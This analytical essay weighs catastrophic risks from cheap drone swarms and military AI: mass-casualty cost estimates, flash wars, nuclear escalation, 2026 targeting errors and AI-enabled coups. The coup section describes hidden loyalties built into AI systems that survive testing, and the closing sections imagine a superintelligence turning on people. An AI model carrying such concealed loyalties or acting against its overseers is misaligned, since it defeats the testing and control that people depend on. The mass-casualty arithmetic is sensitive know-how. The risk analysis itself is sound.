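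In the introduction to his last reply, published on the CNAS website in 2018, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technologically feasible but disagreed about sociology, politics and how human institutions react to technology. That description still seems correct. Advances in drones have shown that people can make them in the millions, but this is little evidence of whether anyone would use them to kill the people of a city.

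### Range, warning and shelter

Other sceptics focused on the attack itself. Kyle Bogosian had argued since 2017 that effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, should not campaign against autonomous weapons. He responded to Aguirre's calculation in the online discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*.

Bogosian first challenged the price of $100 per drone in Aguirre's calculation, arguing that an attacker could not get a useful range at that price. He wrote that $100 drones had a range of about 100 metres, while consumer drones with ranges of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. An armed, self-guiding drone would have less capacity to spare for range.

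Drones would also take time to cross a city, which would give people time to react. Bogosian guessed that small drones would average 20 kilometres an hour among buildings, so they would need half an hour to cover a 10-kilometre radius. The first explosions would be loud, and the news would spread by phone within minutes. Most people are in a building or a vehicle at any given moment, and the rest could soon take shelter. The drones would then run out of power. If such attacks became a known danger, people would spend more time indoors and cities could cover their pavements.

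Aguirre found this highly speculative. He objected that Bogosian allowed for better defences but hardly any improvement in the weapons, and assumed cities would be willing and able to protect every exposed place. Aguirre added that even if these defences worked, people living under covered pavements in fear of drones would already have suffered a serious loss. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better weapons should also imagine better defences.

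The war in Ukraine has mostly answered the objection about range, since FPV drones now reach far behind the front. But they cost up to five times the price Aguirre assumed, which is a reason to prefer the rerun of his calculation to the original. Bogosian's point about shelter has held up better. An attack that killed 100,000 people would have to reach many of them indoors, and neither version of the calculation accounts for that.

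Bogosian thought that building hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines would be a serious industrial undertaking, well beyond a terrorist group. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were a much greater risk than terrorists for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, but he pointed out that weapons bought by a state can later end up with someone else.

### Ordinary drones, used indiscriminately

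In an essay meant to update the warning, Choussat argues mainly that massacring civilians demands less of a drone than fighting soldiers does. A drone on the battlefield has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle, and people still do much of this better than software. A drone used to kill indiscriminately doesn't need any of these abilities. Choussat concludes that the remaining work is to put existing parts together, and that whether this takes 5, 10 or 15 years matters less than whether anyone is ready.

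He also doubts that a city can protect itself. Nets and weapons that burn out electronics can guard a building or a road, but a city is too open to seal off and too crowded with buildings for defenders to see what is coming. Defenders also have to install their equipment in advance, so an attacker can study it and plan around it. Choussat expects most of the deaths to come later, when relief workers cannot reach people who need food or a doctor. Aguirre's arithmetic has another gap here because it counts only the people whom drones kill directly, and this one makes the total too low.

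He thinks such weapons would appeal more to weaker states that want to deter a stronger enemy than to superpowers, which have better weapons. A weaker state could claim, truthfully or not, that its drones were for ordinary military use, because the same factory can make both kinds.

Readers of the essay raised some good objections. Several said that anyone who wants to kill civilians at random already has cheaper and simpler ways, and that terrorists rarely use these to anything near their full potential. Drones are useful when an attacker wants to hit some people and spare others, but Choussat's crude version can't do this. Other readers doubted that a terrorist group could develop the software, because this would take repeated tests that intelligence services would probably notice. One compared the drones to HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that upset the naval balance in 1906 but that rivals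 soon copied and learned to counter.

Choussat replied that nothing else short of a nuclear weapon would let a small state or group threaten a meaningful share of a large city, and that terrorists would not have to invent anything once armies were mass-producing such drones. His forecast therefore depends on states going first, as Bogosian and Aguirre also concluded in 2020. His critics are more convincing on terrorists than on states. State-backed armed groups, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, fall in between because they could probably get the drones but have territory and leaders that an enemy can strike in return.

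### Is a swarm a weapon of mass destruction?

Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition, and people who say they are give different reasons. Russell thinks a weapon self-evidently qualifies if someone can type a command, press "return" and kill a million people. Aguirre similarly asks whether one person can use the weapon to kill many people with very little support, unlike a general, who needs an army to carry out his orders. A large enough autonomous swarm meets both tests, but a large fleet of piloted drones meets neither.

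Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of unconventional weapons, adds a requirement. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he said that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all do enormous harm that their users cannot control. For example, the wind may blow gas meant for soldiers into a town.

Kallenborn thinks a swarm has the same defect because its drones share information. Suppose each of 10,000 drones has a one in a thousand chance of mistaking a civilian for a soldier. About ten will do so if they work separately, but if they share what they see, one drone's mistake can spread to all 10,000. Even if every drone reads its surroundings correctly, the swarm could still draw a wrong conclusion from the combined data. No human could watch so many drones closely enough to catch such errors.

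Kallenborn's answer is therefore narrower than Russell's. He counts drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction only if they are armed and fully autonomous. Maas and colleagues quote him as saying that such swarms could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not the largest hydrogen bombs. Those two bombs killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, so he and Aguirre have about the same scale in mind.

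They disagree about control, though. Kallenborn says a swarm belongs with nuclear and chemical weapons because nobody can fully control it. Aguirre and Choussat fear swarms because an attacker can control them better than those weapons, by choosing the victims or confining the attack to one city, and is therefore more likely to use them. Choussat likewise expects weak states to find swarms a useful deterrent, while Kallenborn expects them to be a poor one. Image recognition still fails easily in unfamiliar terrain, which supports Kallenborn's view for now. As the software improves, swarms will become easier to control, which will weaken his reason for grouping them with nuclear and chemical weapons and strengthen Aguirre's reason for worrying.

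The label matters because governments have given up weapons of this kind before. Russell likes to cite the American biologists and chemists who warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would one day be cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he had become convinced that they would make the United States less safe. A small group that met at Tegmark's house in 2019 discussed a similar deal for drones that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain size. This would let the great powers keep their robot submarines and tanks while outlawing the small weapons that make killing on this scale affordable. An 1868 declaration set the precedent by banning exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell thinks such a deal would be better than nothing but worse than a full ban, since manufacturers would keep pushing the limit and a black market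 would probably appear.

### Ten billion drones

Turchin is one of the few people who have tried to work out what it would take to kill everyone with drones. His 2018 model rounds the world's population up from about 8 billion to 10 billion and uses the cheapest camera drone then on sale, which cost $30. He assumes that every drone reaches and kills one person, with no malfunctions and no defences. Under these very generous assumptions, the drones alone would cost $300 billion, which he considers too much even for a superpower.

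Turchin takes $100 billion as the most a superpower would pay, because the largest military projects, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines, cost somewhat more than that over several years. One drone for each of 10 billion people could then cost at most $10. He considers this achievable because ordinary economies of scale cut the unit cost about sevenfold when output grows a thousandfold, which leads him to expect a price of around $1.30. At that price, $100 billion would buy tens of billions of drones.

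Cheap drones are only one of his conditions. The drones would also need a range of more than a thousand kilometres, possibly with the help of larger carriers, and the ability to get through defences that had fallen behind. States would have to build enormous drone armies as strategic weapons, probably in an arms race or a world war. A mistaken command or a cyberattack, for example, would then have to set these armies on all of humanity. All this would have to happen before much more capable AI arrived.

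Turchin puts the chance of human extinction through this chain of events at about 1 per cent. This is best read as "possible, but unlikely", because he gives no period for the estimate and doesn't calculate it from the conditions. The four conditions aren't independent, since an arms race would both lower prices and enlarge stockpiles, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If they were independent and each had one chance in three, the chance of all four would be about 1.2 per cent, but one in three is very generous for some of them.

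Since 2018, drone prices have stayed well above Turchin's $10 limit. The drones that kill soldiers in Ukraine cost about fifty times that much, even though Ukraine makes them by the million. Turchin also relied on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. Maas and colleagues estimated that sales were around 5 million in 2020 and expected them to reach 9.6 million by 2030.

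Some people would be very hard to reach however much an attacker spent. Turchin himself names the crews of nuclear submarines, who can stay underwater for six months or more, and the inhabitants of the remotest islands. A weapon that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave 8 million people alive, and they would be the hardest for drones to find.

### Factories and freight

The table below extends the rerun of Aguirre's calculation. It assumes that each drone costs $500, that one person dies for every four drones, and that delivery doubles the total cost. The last column compares the number of drones with the 10 million that Ukraine makes in a year.

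| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost | Ukrainian output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400,000 | $400 million | two weeks |
| 1 million | 4 million | $4 billion | five months |
| 800 million | 3.2 billion | $3.2 trillion | 320 years |
| 8 billion | 32 billion | $32 trillion | 3,200 years |

Even if every drone killed someone, as in Turchin's model, Ukraine would need 800 years to make enough drones to kill everyone alive. Nobody publishes a reliable total for world production, but if all countries together made 30 million drones a year, a generous guess, they would still need more than 250 years. If an attacker only matched Ukraine's overall rate of 27 drones per casualty, all the numbers in the table except the deaths would be nearly seven times larger.

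Drone output could rise above its present level. The world's factories make more than a billion smartphones a year, and a phone contains many of the same parts as a drone. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's guess that China could make 4 billion FPV drones a year may be far too high, but even at that rate, making 32 billion would take eight years. Other governments would have that time to notice that a country was making several drones for every person on Earth, and they would surely act before it finished.

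The row for a million deaths is the most troubling. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths, across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years, which is a much lower threshold than Turchin's. They judged that swarms were unlikely to reach it in the near future, and one of their main reasons was limited production. They cited a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine now makes 82,000 drones, the total in that estimate, about every three days.

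So their argument based on production no longer holds at the threshold they set. They partly anticipated this, writing that industrial conditions could change rapidly if states came to see drones as decisive in a war between equals. They also noted that the US Navy was already considering swarms of up to a million drones in 2020.

Their other reasons have held up better. A drone that flies for only minutes has to start close to its victims, so an attacker would have to move huge numbers of drones near population centres in several parts of the world without being stopped. Turchin estimates that a billion drones of only 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and most drones now in use are far heavier. Larger drones could each kill more than one person, but the supply of munitions would then limit the number of deaths. The states best able to organise such an attack also already have nuclear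 weapons, which would kill people faster. Maas and colleagues therefore expect armies to add swarms to their existing deterrents rather than replace them.

Killing a million people in one country, for instance in a genocide or a long siege, would take far less organisation than killing a million across several regions. It would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe, though it would be one of the worst crimes in history. They list genocide among the uses that researchers have hardly explored.

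### Weapons that copy themselves

In all these calculations, an attacker needs about twice as many drones to kill twice as many people, and has to make and deliver every one of them. A drone usually destroys itself when it kills someone, and one that misses soon runs out of power.

Unlike a drone, a pathogen multiplies in each victim. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread from a single city to every continent and killed millions of people without anyone having to manufacture or transport it. Turchin therefore thinks that killing everyone with biological weapons could cost thousands of times less than with drones. A 1969 United Nations study estimated that harming civilians cost 800 times as much with nuclear weapons as with biological ones, though Maas and colleagues, who cite the study, warn that it is badly out of date.

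Because pathogens spread by themselves, they can come back to the country that released them, which makes them unattractive to most attackers. Drones stay roughly where their owner sends them, so a government that wants to win a war and survive it has good reason to prefer them. The greatest extinction risk comes from people who want everyone dead, themselves included, and they would have the least use for drones.

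The comparison would change if machines could copy themselves too. No factory today can build both robots and more factories, but Turchin includes such factories in his list of future developments. With enough of them, the number of drones would grow as an epidemic does, and his $100 billion ceiling and Ukraine's annual output would be of little use for estimating how many people drones could kill.

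## Could drones lead to catastrophe through war or the seizure of power?

Manufacturing and shipping capacity limit how many people drones could kill directly. These limits wouldn't apply to deaths from a nuclear war that drones helped to start, because the warheads already exist. Someone who used drones to take power would need only enough to frighten people into obeying, not billions.

Maas and colleagues saw much more potential for catastrophe in AI combined with nuclear weapons than in drone swarms. They cite a 1962 American war plan that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Famine could kill many more. By one estimate, smoke from 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would damage harvests enough to put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists dispute the models behind such figures. A large nuclear war would be a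 global catastrophe by almost any threshold. It is less clear whether it would be an existential one, since some analysts expect humanity to recover even from a war that killed more than 90 per cent of people, and others expect a slow collapse afterwards.

### Does losing only machines make war easier to start?

Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers will die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines would make war more acceptable at home and therefore easier to start, even between major powers. Aguirre notes that the United States has shown little reluctance to use drones to strike people in certain other countries. He expects more states to do the same once they can strike cheaply, with little risk to their own side and a good chance that nobody can prove who did it.

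Kyle Bogosian disagreed in the comments under Aguirre's post. He thought states go to war over national interests and that more precise weapons had never made them much more willing to fight. He also argued that an incident is less likely to escalate if few people die. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to retaliate and then called off the strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if Iran had killed an American crew.

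The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is less reassuring. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and both sent large numbers of drones across the border. The conflict began with a massacre of tourists and Indian strikes in response, not with the drones, but using drones didn't keep it small. Within a few days the two sides were attacking each other's air bases with missiles.

Aguirre and Bogosian could both be right. If drones doubled the number of clashes between nuclear powers but halved the chance that each clash would grow into a war, the overall risk of war would stay the same, but nobody has measured either effect. Bogosian also asked how the same weapons could dangerously escalate a conflict yet seem safe to the people using them. One answer is that leaders can correctly judge that the first strike is safe but misjudge where the enemy's response will lead.

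### Faster than people can follow

Aguirre worried most about autonomous weapons fighting each other. An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but if it can predict their behavior, an enemy with autonomous weapons may be able to predict and exploit it too. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons faster and less predictable. A weapon that held back to avoid escalation would also be at a disadvantage.

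Suppose two navies patrol a disputed line at sea with armed drones, and each navy's software treats a fast approach as an attack. One drone swerves towards the line to avoid a flock of birds. The nearest drone on the other side fires, the drones around it join in, and dozens of aircraft are destroyed before an officer on either side has read the first alert. Neither government chose to fight, but each now has losses to explain and video that seems to show the other side attacking.

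Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared it to the flash crashes that trading software has caused in stock markets, where people can't intervene within milliseconds. In the best-known crash, in May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and mostly recovered within the hour. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades afterwards and now pause trading when prices move too fast, but there is no equivalent body to pause a war.

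The comparison has a limit, though, because drones have to fly to their targets. Most small ones travel no faster than a car on a motorway, so a clash between them can't spread across a continent in seconds. A flash war would probably end as a lost battle, and people would then decide how to respond, though they might decide badly. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that leaders of nuclear-armed states will feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what has happened.

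Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise philanthropists, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for this reason. Besides faster decisions, it warns that people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, that complicated systems have more accidents, and that military competition encourages governments to deploy weapons before they are safe. That competition has continued. The American military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April, according to *What happens when war gets automated?*, Founders Pledge's 2026 follow-up.

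### Drones and nuclear forces

Maas and colleagues distinguish several ways a nuclear war could begin. A state might escalate intentionally because it thinks it can destroy the enemy's weapons first. It might escalate inadvertently because its information is wrong. It might also escalate accidentally, if people and machines fail together and cause a launch without a proper decision. Finally, a third party could provoke two states into war, for instance by hacking one and making the other look responsible.

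AI could contribute in six ways:

- A government could let software authorise launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict until people had too little time to decide.
- It could cause a failure in something nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid.
- It could spread false information during a crisis.
- Hackers could use it to attack nuclear command systems.
- It could help one state find and threaten another's nuclear weapons.

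Few governments appear to want software that launches nuclear missiles by itself, though it is the most familiar of these fears. The Soviet Union came close to building it with a system called Perimeter. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, Perimeter could launch the country's missiles with only a few human operators involved if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. Presidents Biden and Xi later publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and Founders Pledge reports that the United States put this into law a few weeks afterwards.

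Drones are most relevant to the search for hidden weapons. A state whose missile launchers and submarines are hard to find can wait out a possible false alarm, because it can still retaliate if the attack is real. If it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy is tracking all of them, waiting becomes dangerous and it has a reason to fire first. The enemy knows this, and so has more reason to fire first too. Maas and colleagues have the same worry about autonomous machines that loiter near nuclear forces, because a government may take them for scouts sent ahead of an attack even if their owner only wants to keep watch.

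Ukraine has already used drones to attack parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects incoming ballistic missiles, and American officials told Kyiv that such attacks could unsettle Moscow. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 smuggled drones to attack Russian aircraft, including Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10 of them.

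Russia's nuclear doctrine, which it had revised in November 2024, allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. It also listed drones among the weapons whose massed launch across the Russian border could justify nuclear use. Russia nevertheless responded to the raid on its bombers with conventional missiles and drones.

This is some evidence that attacks on nuclear forces don't automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the raid was the start of a nuclear strike. It would have had to consider that possibility if the drones had been American. The raid also shows that drones don't need much autonomy to create this danger, since human pilots flew them for at least part of the way. Ukraine was able to destroy some of the aircraft that carry Russia's nuclear weapons because the drones were cheap and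 easy to hide.

### AI that advises commanders

Most of the pathways that Maas and colleagues describe don't require drones, only software that people use to learn what is happening or decide what to do. Such software was involved in two dangerous mistakes during the American war with Iran in 2026.

In the spring, an intelligence report circulated in the American military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the warning was false. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with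 classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look as if it had gone through the usual checks.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials reread the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One person told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since CNN relied on four anonymous sources and even a wrongful boarding might have ended in a diplomatic quarrel. In 1999, after the CIA got the location of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade wrong, American aircraft bombed it and killed three Chinese journalists, but China did not respond with force. Still, the officials caught the mistake about the ship only because they had time to look again, and faster operations would reduce that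 time.

In the other mistake, an American strike on 28 February hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. It summarises Los Angeles Times reporting that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that some of its computer systems didn't share information with one another. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site.

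AI's share of the blame remains unclear. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, but the findings were still unpublished in October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the retired general's belief but gives no proof. Out-of-date records could have misled a human planner too, as they did in Belgrade. The pace of the strikes probably made such an error harder to catch. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

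As far as anyone knows, a person approved the attack in Minab, and people would have boarded the Chinese ship. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented either mistake. People who worry mainly about an accidental war should probably worry about this kind of AI at least as much as about drones.

### Soldiers' lives against a nuclear war

The strongest humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that fewer soldiers die if they can stay at home. Aguirre tried to weigh this against the risk of nuclear war. He assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 billion and 7 billion people in its first year, and cited estimates that put its probability over the next few decades at 0.5 to 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent, they would add 0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion = 500,000 expected deaths at the low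 end. At the high end they would add 140 million, which Aguirre rounds to 150 million.

Bogosian replied that about 87,000 people were dying each year in wars involving states, and that preventing a quarter of these deaths through automation would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He conceded that raising the probability of nuclear war by a tenth would still outweigh this, but he thought that figure too pessimistic. He also pointed out that Aguirre's range is misleading, because it comes from multiplying the lowest guesses together and then the highest. With middling values of 4 billion deaths and a 10 per cent probability of nuclear war, raising that probability by a tenth would add 40 million expected deaths.

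If machines save N soldiers and a nuclear war would kill M people, the machines do more harm than good once they raise the probability of that war by more than N ÷ M. For example, if they save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an extra one-in-20,000 chance of nuclear war (0.005 percentage points) would cancel out the benefit.

The next table uses Bogosian's larger figure of 650,000 lives saved. The last column gives the relative increase in the probability of nuclear war that would cancel out that benefit.

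| Deaths in a nuclear war | Starting probability | Cost of a 10% relative rise | Rise that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 500,000 | 13% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 140 million | 0.05% |

Bogosian's argument holds only in the top row, and only if autonomous weapons raise the risk by less than 13 per cent. In the other rows, even a tiny increase leads to more deaths than the weapons prevent. He acknowledged during the exchange that the risk of escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had been discussing.

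But the calculation assumes that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely, which is the point he and Aguirre dispute. If incidents in which nobody dies are easier to settle, the weapons could make nuclear war less likely, and the same arithmetic would strongly favour them. In the middle row, a 1 per cent fall in the risk would save 4 million expected lives. So the calculation is good evidence that the effect on nuclear war matters more than the effect on soldiers' lives, but it doesn't show whether the effect on nuclear war is good or bad.

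The saving of a quarter is also a guess. Scharre thinks people will probably still have to suffer and die for wars to end politically. A government that has lost only machines may order more. If so, robot armies would postpone deaths, or shift them from soldiers to civilians, more than they would prevent them.

### An army that cannot refuse

A ruler who wants to crush a protest or ignore an election needs other people to carry out the orders, and sometimes they refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But this check is unreliable. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the Chinese leadership removed him and sent the army in anyway.

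Daniel Suarez, the novelist who spoke against lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, feared that they could threaten democracy. In the Middle Ages, a few armoured knights could dominate everyone else. Gunpowder made large armies of ordinary men more useful, so rulers needed the cooperation of many more people, which Suarez believed helped representative government spread. Autonomous weapons could reverse this trend by reducing the number of people needed to fight.

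Noah Smith, the blogger who interviewed Azhnyuk, made much the same argument in a 2014 essay for Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*. He believed that ordinary people owed much of their political power to guns, which made armies of ordinary people hard to beat. He thought they would lose that power once robot armies became more cost-effective than human infantry. Smith had a wealthy elite in mind as well as governments, since anyone rich enough could own such an army.

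History is more complicated than either of them suggests. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had some of the largest infantry armies ever assembled, but needing millions of soldiers did not make either country free. A dictator can get obedience through fear, propaganda and secret police, but still has to keep the police and the army loyal, or at least stop them from acting together. Machines would make this much easier.

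Aguirre describes a dilemma for designers of autonomous weapons. A weapon that can refuse illegal orders might also refuse legal ones, but one that can't refuse removes a barrier that has sometimes prevented atrocities. He expects designers to choose obedience. He also notes that non-lethal weapons could be dangerous, because a government that could subdue crowds without killing anyone would find repression easier and less embarrassing.

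The drones would not be hard to get. One for every hundred people in a country of 50 million would be half a million drones. At $500 each, they would cost $250 million, and Ukraine's factories could make them in less than three weeks. But technicians would still have to charge, repair and transport them, and they could refuse to work, as soldiers can refuse to fire. There would be far fewer technicians than soldiers in an army, though, so a ruler could more easily watch them, pay them well or replace them.

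Drones also can't collect taxes, run a port or keep hospitals open, and a government that frightened everyone into hiding would soon run out of money. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about AI systems that could do that kind of work too, and that match or surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A head of state or the head of an AI company could use these systems to replace the officials, engineers and officers whose cooperation a coup now requires.

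They describe three things that would make such a coup easier. AI systems might be loyal to the leader of an institution rather than to the law. Developers might build secret loyalties into AI systems that survive testing, so that systems an army bought would one day obey someone else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to much better AI. The plotters wouldn't need to control every weapon, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

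Drones would supply the force in this scenario, but AI would do most of the work of organising the coup and running the country afterwards, so the danger lies somewhere between cheap drones and superintelligence. The AI in this scenario obeys people, and an AI that commanded the machines for its own ends would be a different problem. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments require military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. This is one way to deal with Aguirre's dilemma, but armies would have to accept weapons that sometimes refuse orders.

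### Cheap drones also arm the weak

Cheap drones have so far helped people fighting stronger enemies at least as much as they have helped the rich, whom Smith expected to own robot armies. Ukraine has used them to hold off a larger army. Russell and his co-authors expected autonomous weapons to shift power away from states. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 flew FPV drones in their final offensive. His government had aircraft, tanks and, on paper, a much larger army, but many of its soldiers no longer wanted to fight for him.

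In Myanmar, rebels used cheap drones to help capture dozens of military posts in late 2023. The junta had more money and a powerful supplier, so it could copy the tactic on a larger scale. It bought Chinese drones and jamming equipment and won back some of the territory. This pattern may become common, since autonomy and mass production both favour the side with the larger budget.

Drones that help rebels may not be good for democracy either. Aguirre thinks that autonomous weapons would be ideal for assassination, because they reduce the killer's risk of being caught and the need to face the victim. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, with a remotely controlled machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. Maas and colleagues write that AI reportedly corrected for the delay in the signal. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put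 the chance that "slaughterbots" will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035 at 75 per cent when Founders Pledge cited the estimate in 2026.

A society in which anyone can kill a judge or a candidate from a distance is not much freer than one in which only the government can. Frightened voters may also accept surveillance and emergency powers that they would otherwise reject, so drones owned by people with little power could indirectly help a would-be dictator.

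Drones alone currently favour disorder more than tyranny, probably because rebels and rulers have different aims. Rebels can succeed by making a country too dangerous to govern, and cheap drones are already good enough for that. A ruler has to find particular people among millions and control the rest for years, which requires better software and a great deal of information about the population. As AI improves, the balance is likely to shift towards the ruler.

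A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if one group takes power over the whole world and keeps it. Dictators of a single country, however brutal, die, quarrel with their generals or lose wars, and the people they ruled can recover. One commenter under Aguirre's post thought a lasting global takeover was about as likely as some of the existential catastrophes people usually worry about, and that autocrats who no longer needed popular support might be one of the most troubling results of autonomous weapons.

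The only numerical estimates the commenter knew of came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who guessed in a 2008 essay that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about half a per cent per century. But Caplan made his guess before cheap drones or capable AI existed, and a world government would first have to disarm or defeat several nuclear powers, which no number of small drones could do.

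## What could a superintelligence do that a mass of drones could not?

A superintelligence might find a way to disarm several nuclear powers, which no number of small drones could do. This assumes that somebody builds one and that it turns against people, and neither is certain. It might think much faster than its opponents, run in more copies than there are experts to oppose it, or think better than any of them. Today's AI systems already have the first two advantages to some degree.

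### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, calculated that a human brain simulated on a computer could earn a PhD in less than five minutes, compared with more than eight years for a person. That is at least 800,000 times human speed. If a general took one minute to reach the phone after an alarm, the simulated brain would have the equivalent of more than a year and a half to plan its next move.

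No AI is known to think that fast, but OpenAI's agents solved a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, which gives some idea of what AI can do now. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

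According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Multiplying the two gives about 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent about 100 years of nonstop work, or a person working 2,000 hours a year about 440 years.

These figures measure how long the machines ran. We can't use them to work out how much human labour the proof would have taken, because an agent and a mathematician don't do the same amount of work in an hour. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while solving the problem. That averages about 40 tokens a second for each agent, perhaps ten times as fast as a person talks. Nobody has published how much of this text was useful, and thousands of agents may have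 tried the same failed approaches.

The total of 880,000 is probably too high as well. OpenAI first spread its agents over several problems. It moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a group of nearly 100 had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. If that group started at the same time as the others, the full 10,000 worked together for only about 38 hours, for a combined 43 years of continuous work.

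People also did part of the work. OpenAI's staff gave the agents the Euler solution, passed useful insights between groups and switched to a better-trained version of the model during the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations could break down under an irregular force, and the remaining step was to prove this for a smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used OpenAI's models in his own work on these problems, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work before he released it, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

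The elapsed time matters more than the agent-hours because opponents in a conflict have to respond to each other in real time. Ukraine took about five months to learn to stop most of Russia's jet-powered drones. An enemy that could solve a very hard problem every four days would be difficult to keep up with.

But mathematics suits a fast mind unusually well, since it needs no laboratory or raw materials. Most projects include some waiting. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and a machine thinks s times faster than people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

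1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose engineers spend nine months designing a machine and three months building and testing it. A mind that could design it a million times faster would still need the three months, so the whole project would go only four times faster. Even if design took up 99 per cent of the time, the project could go at most a hundred times faster.

### Three hundred million remote workers

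Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the effort at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. For $6.5 million, one could buy 13,000 FPV drones, the number Ukraine makes in about half a day.

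The price of such work is falling fast. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given task to about a third. Together, these make the work at least four times cheaper every year. At that rate, it would be a million times cheaper after ten years, and a run like OpenAI's would cost a few dollars.

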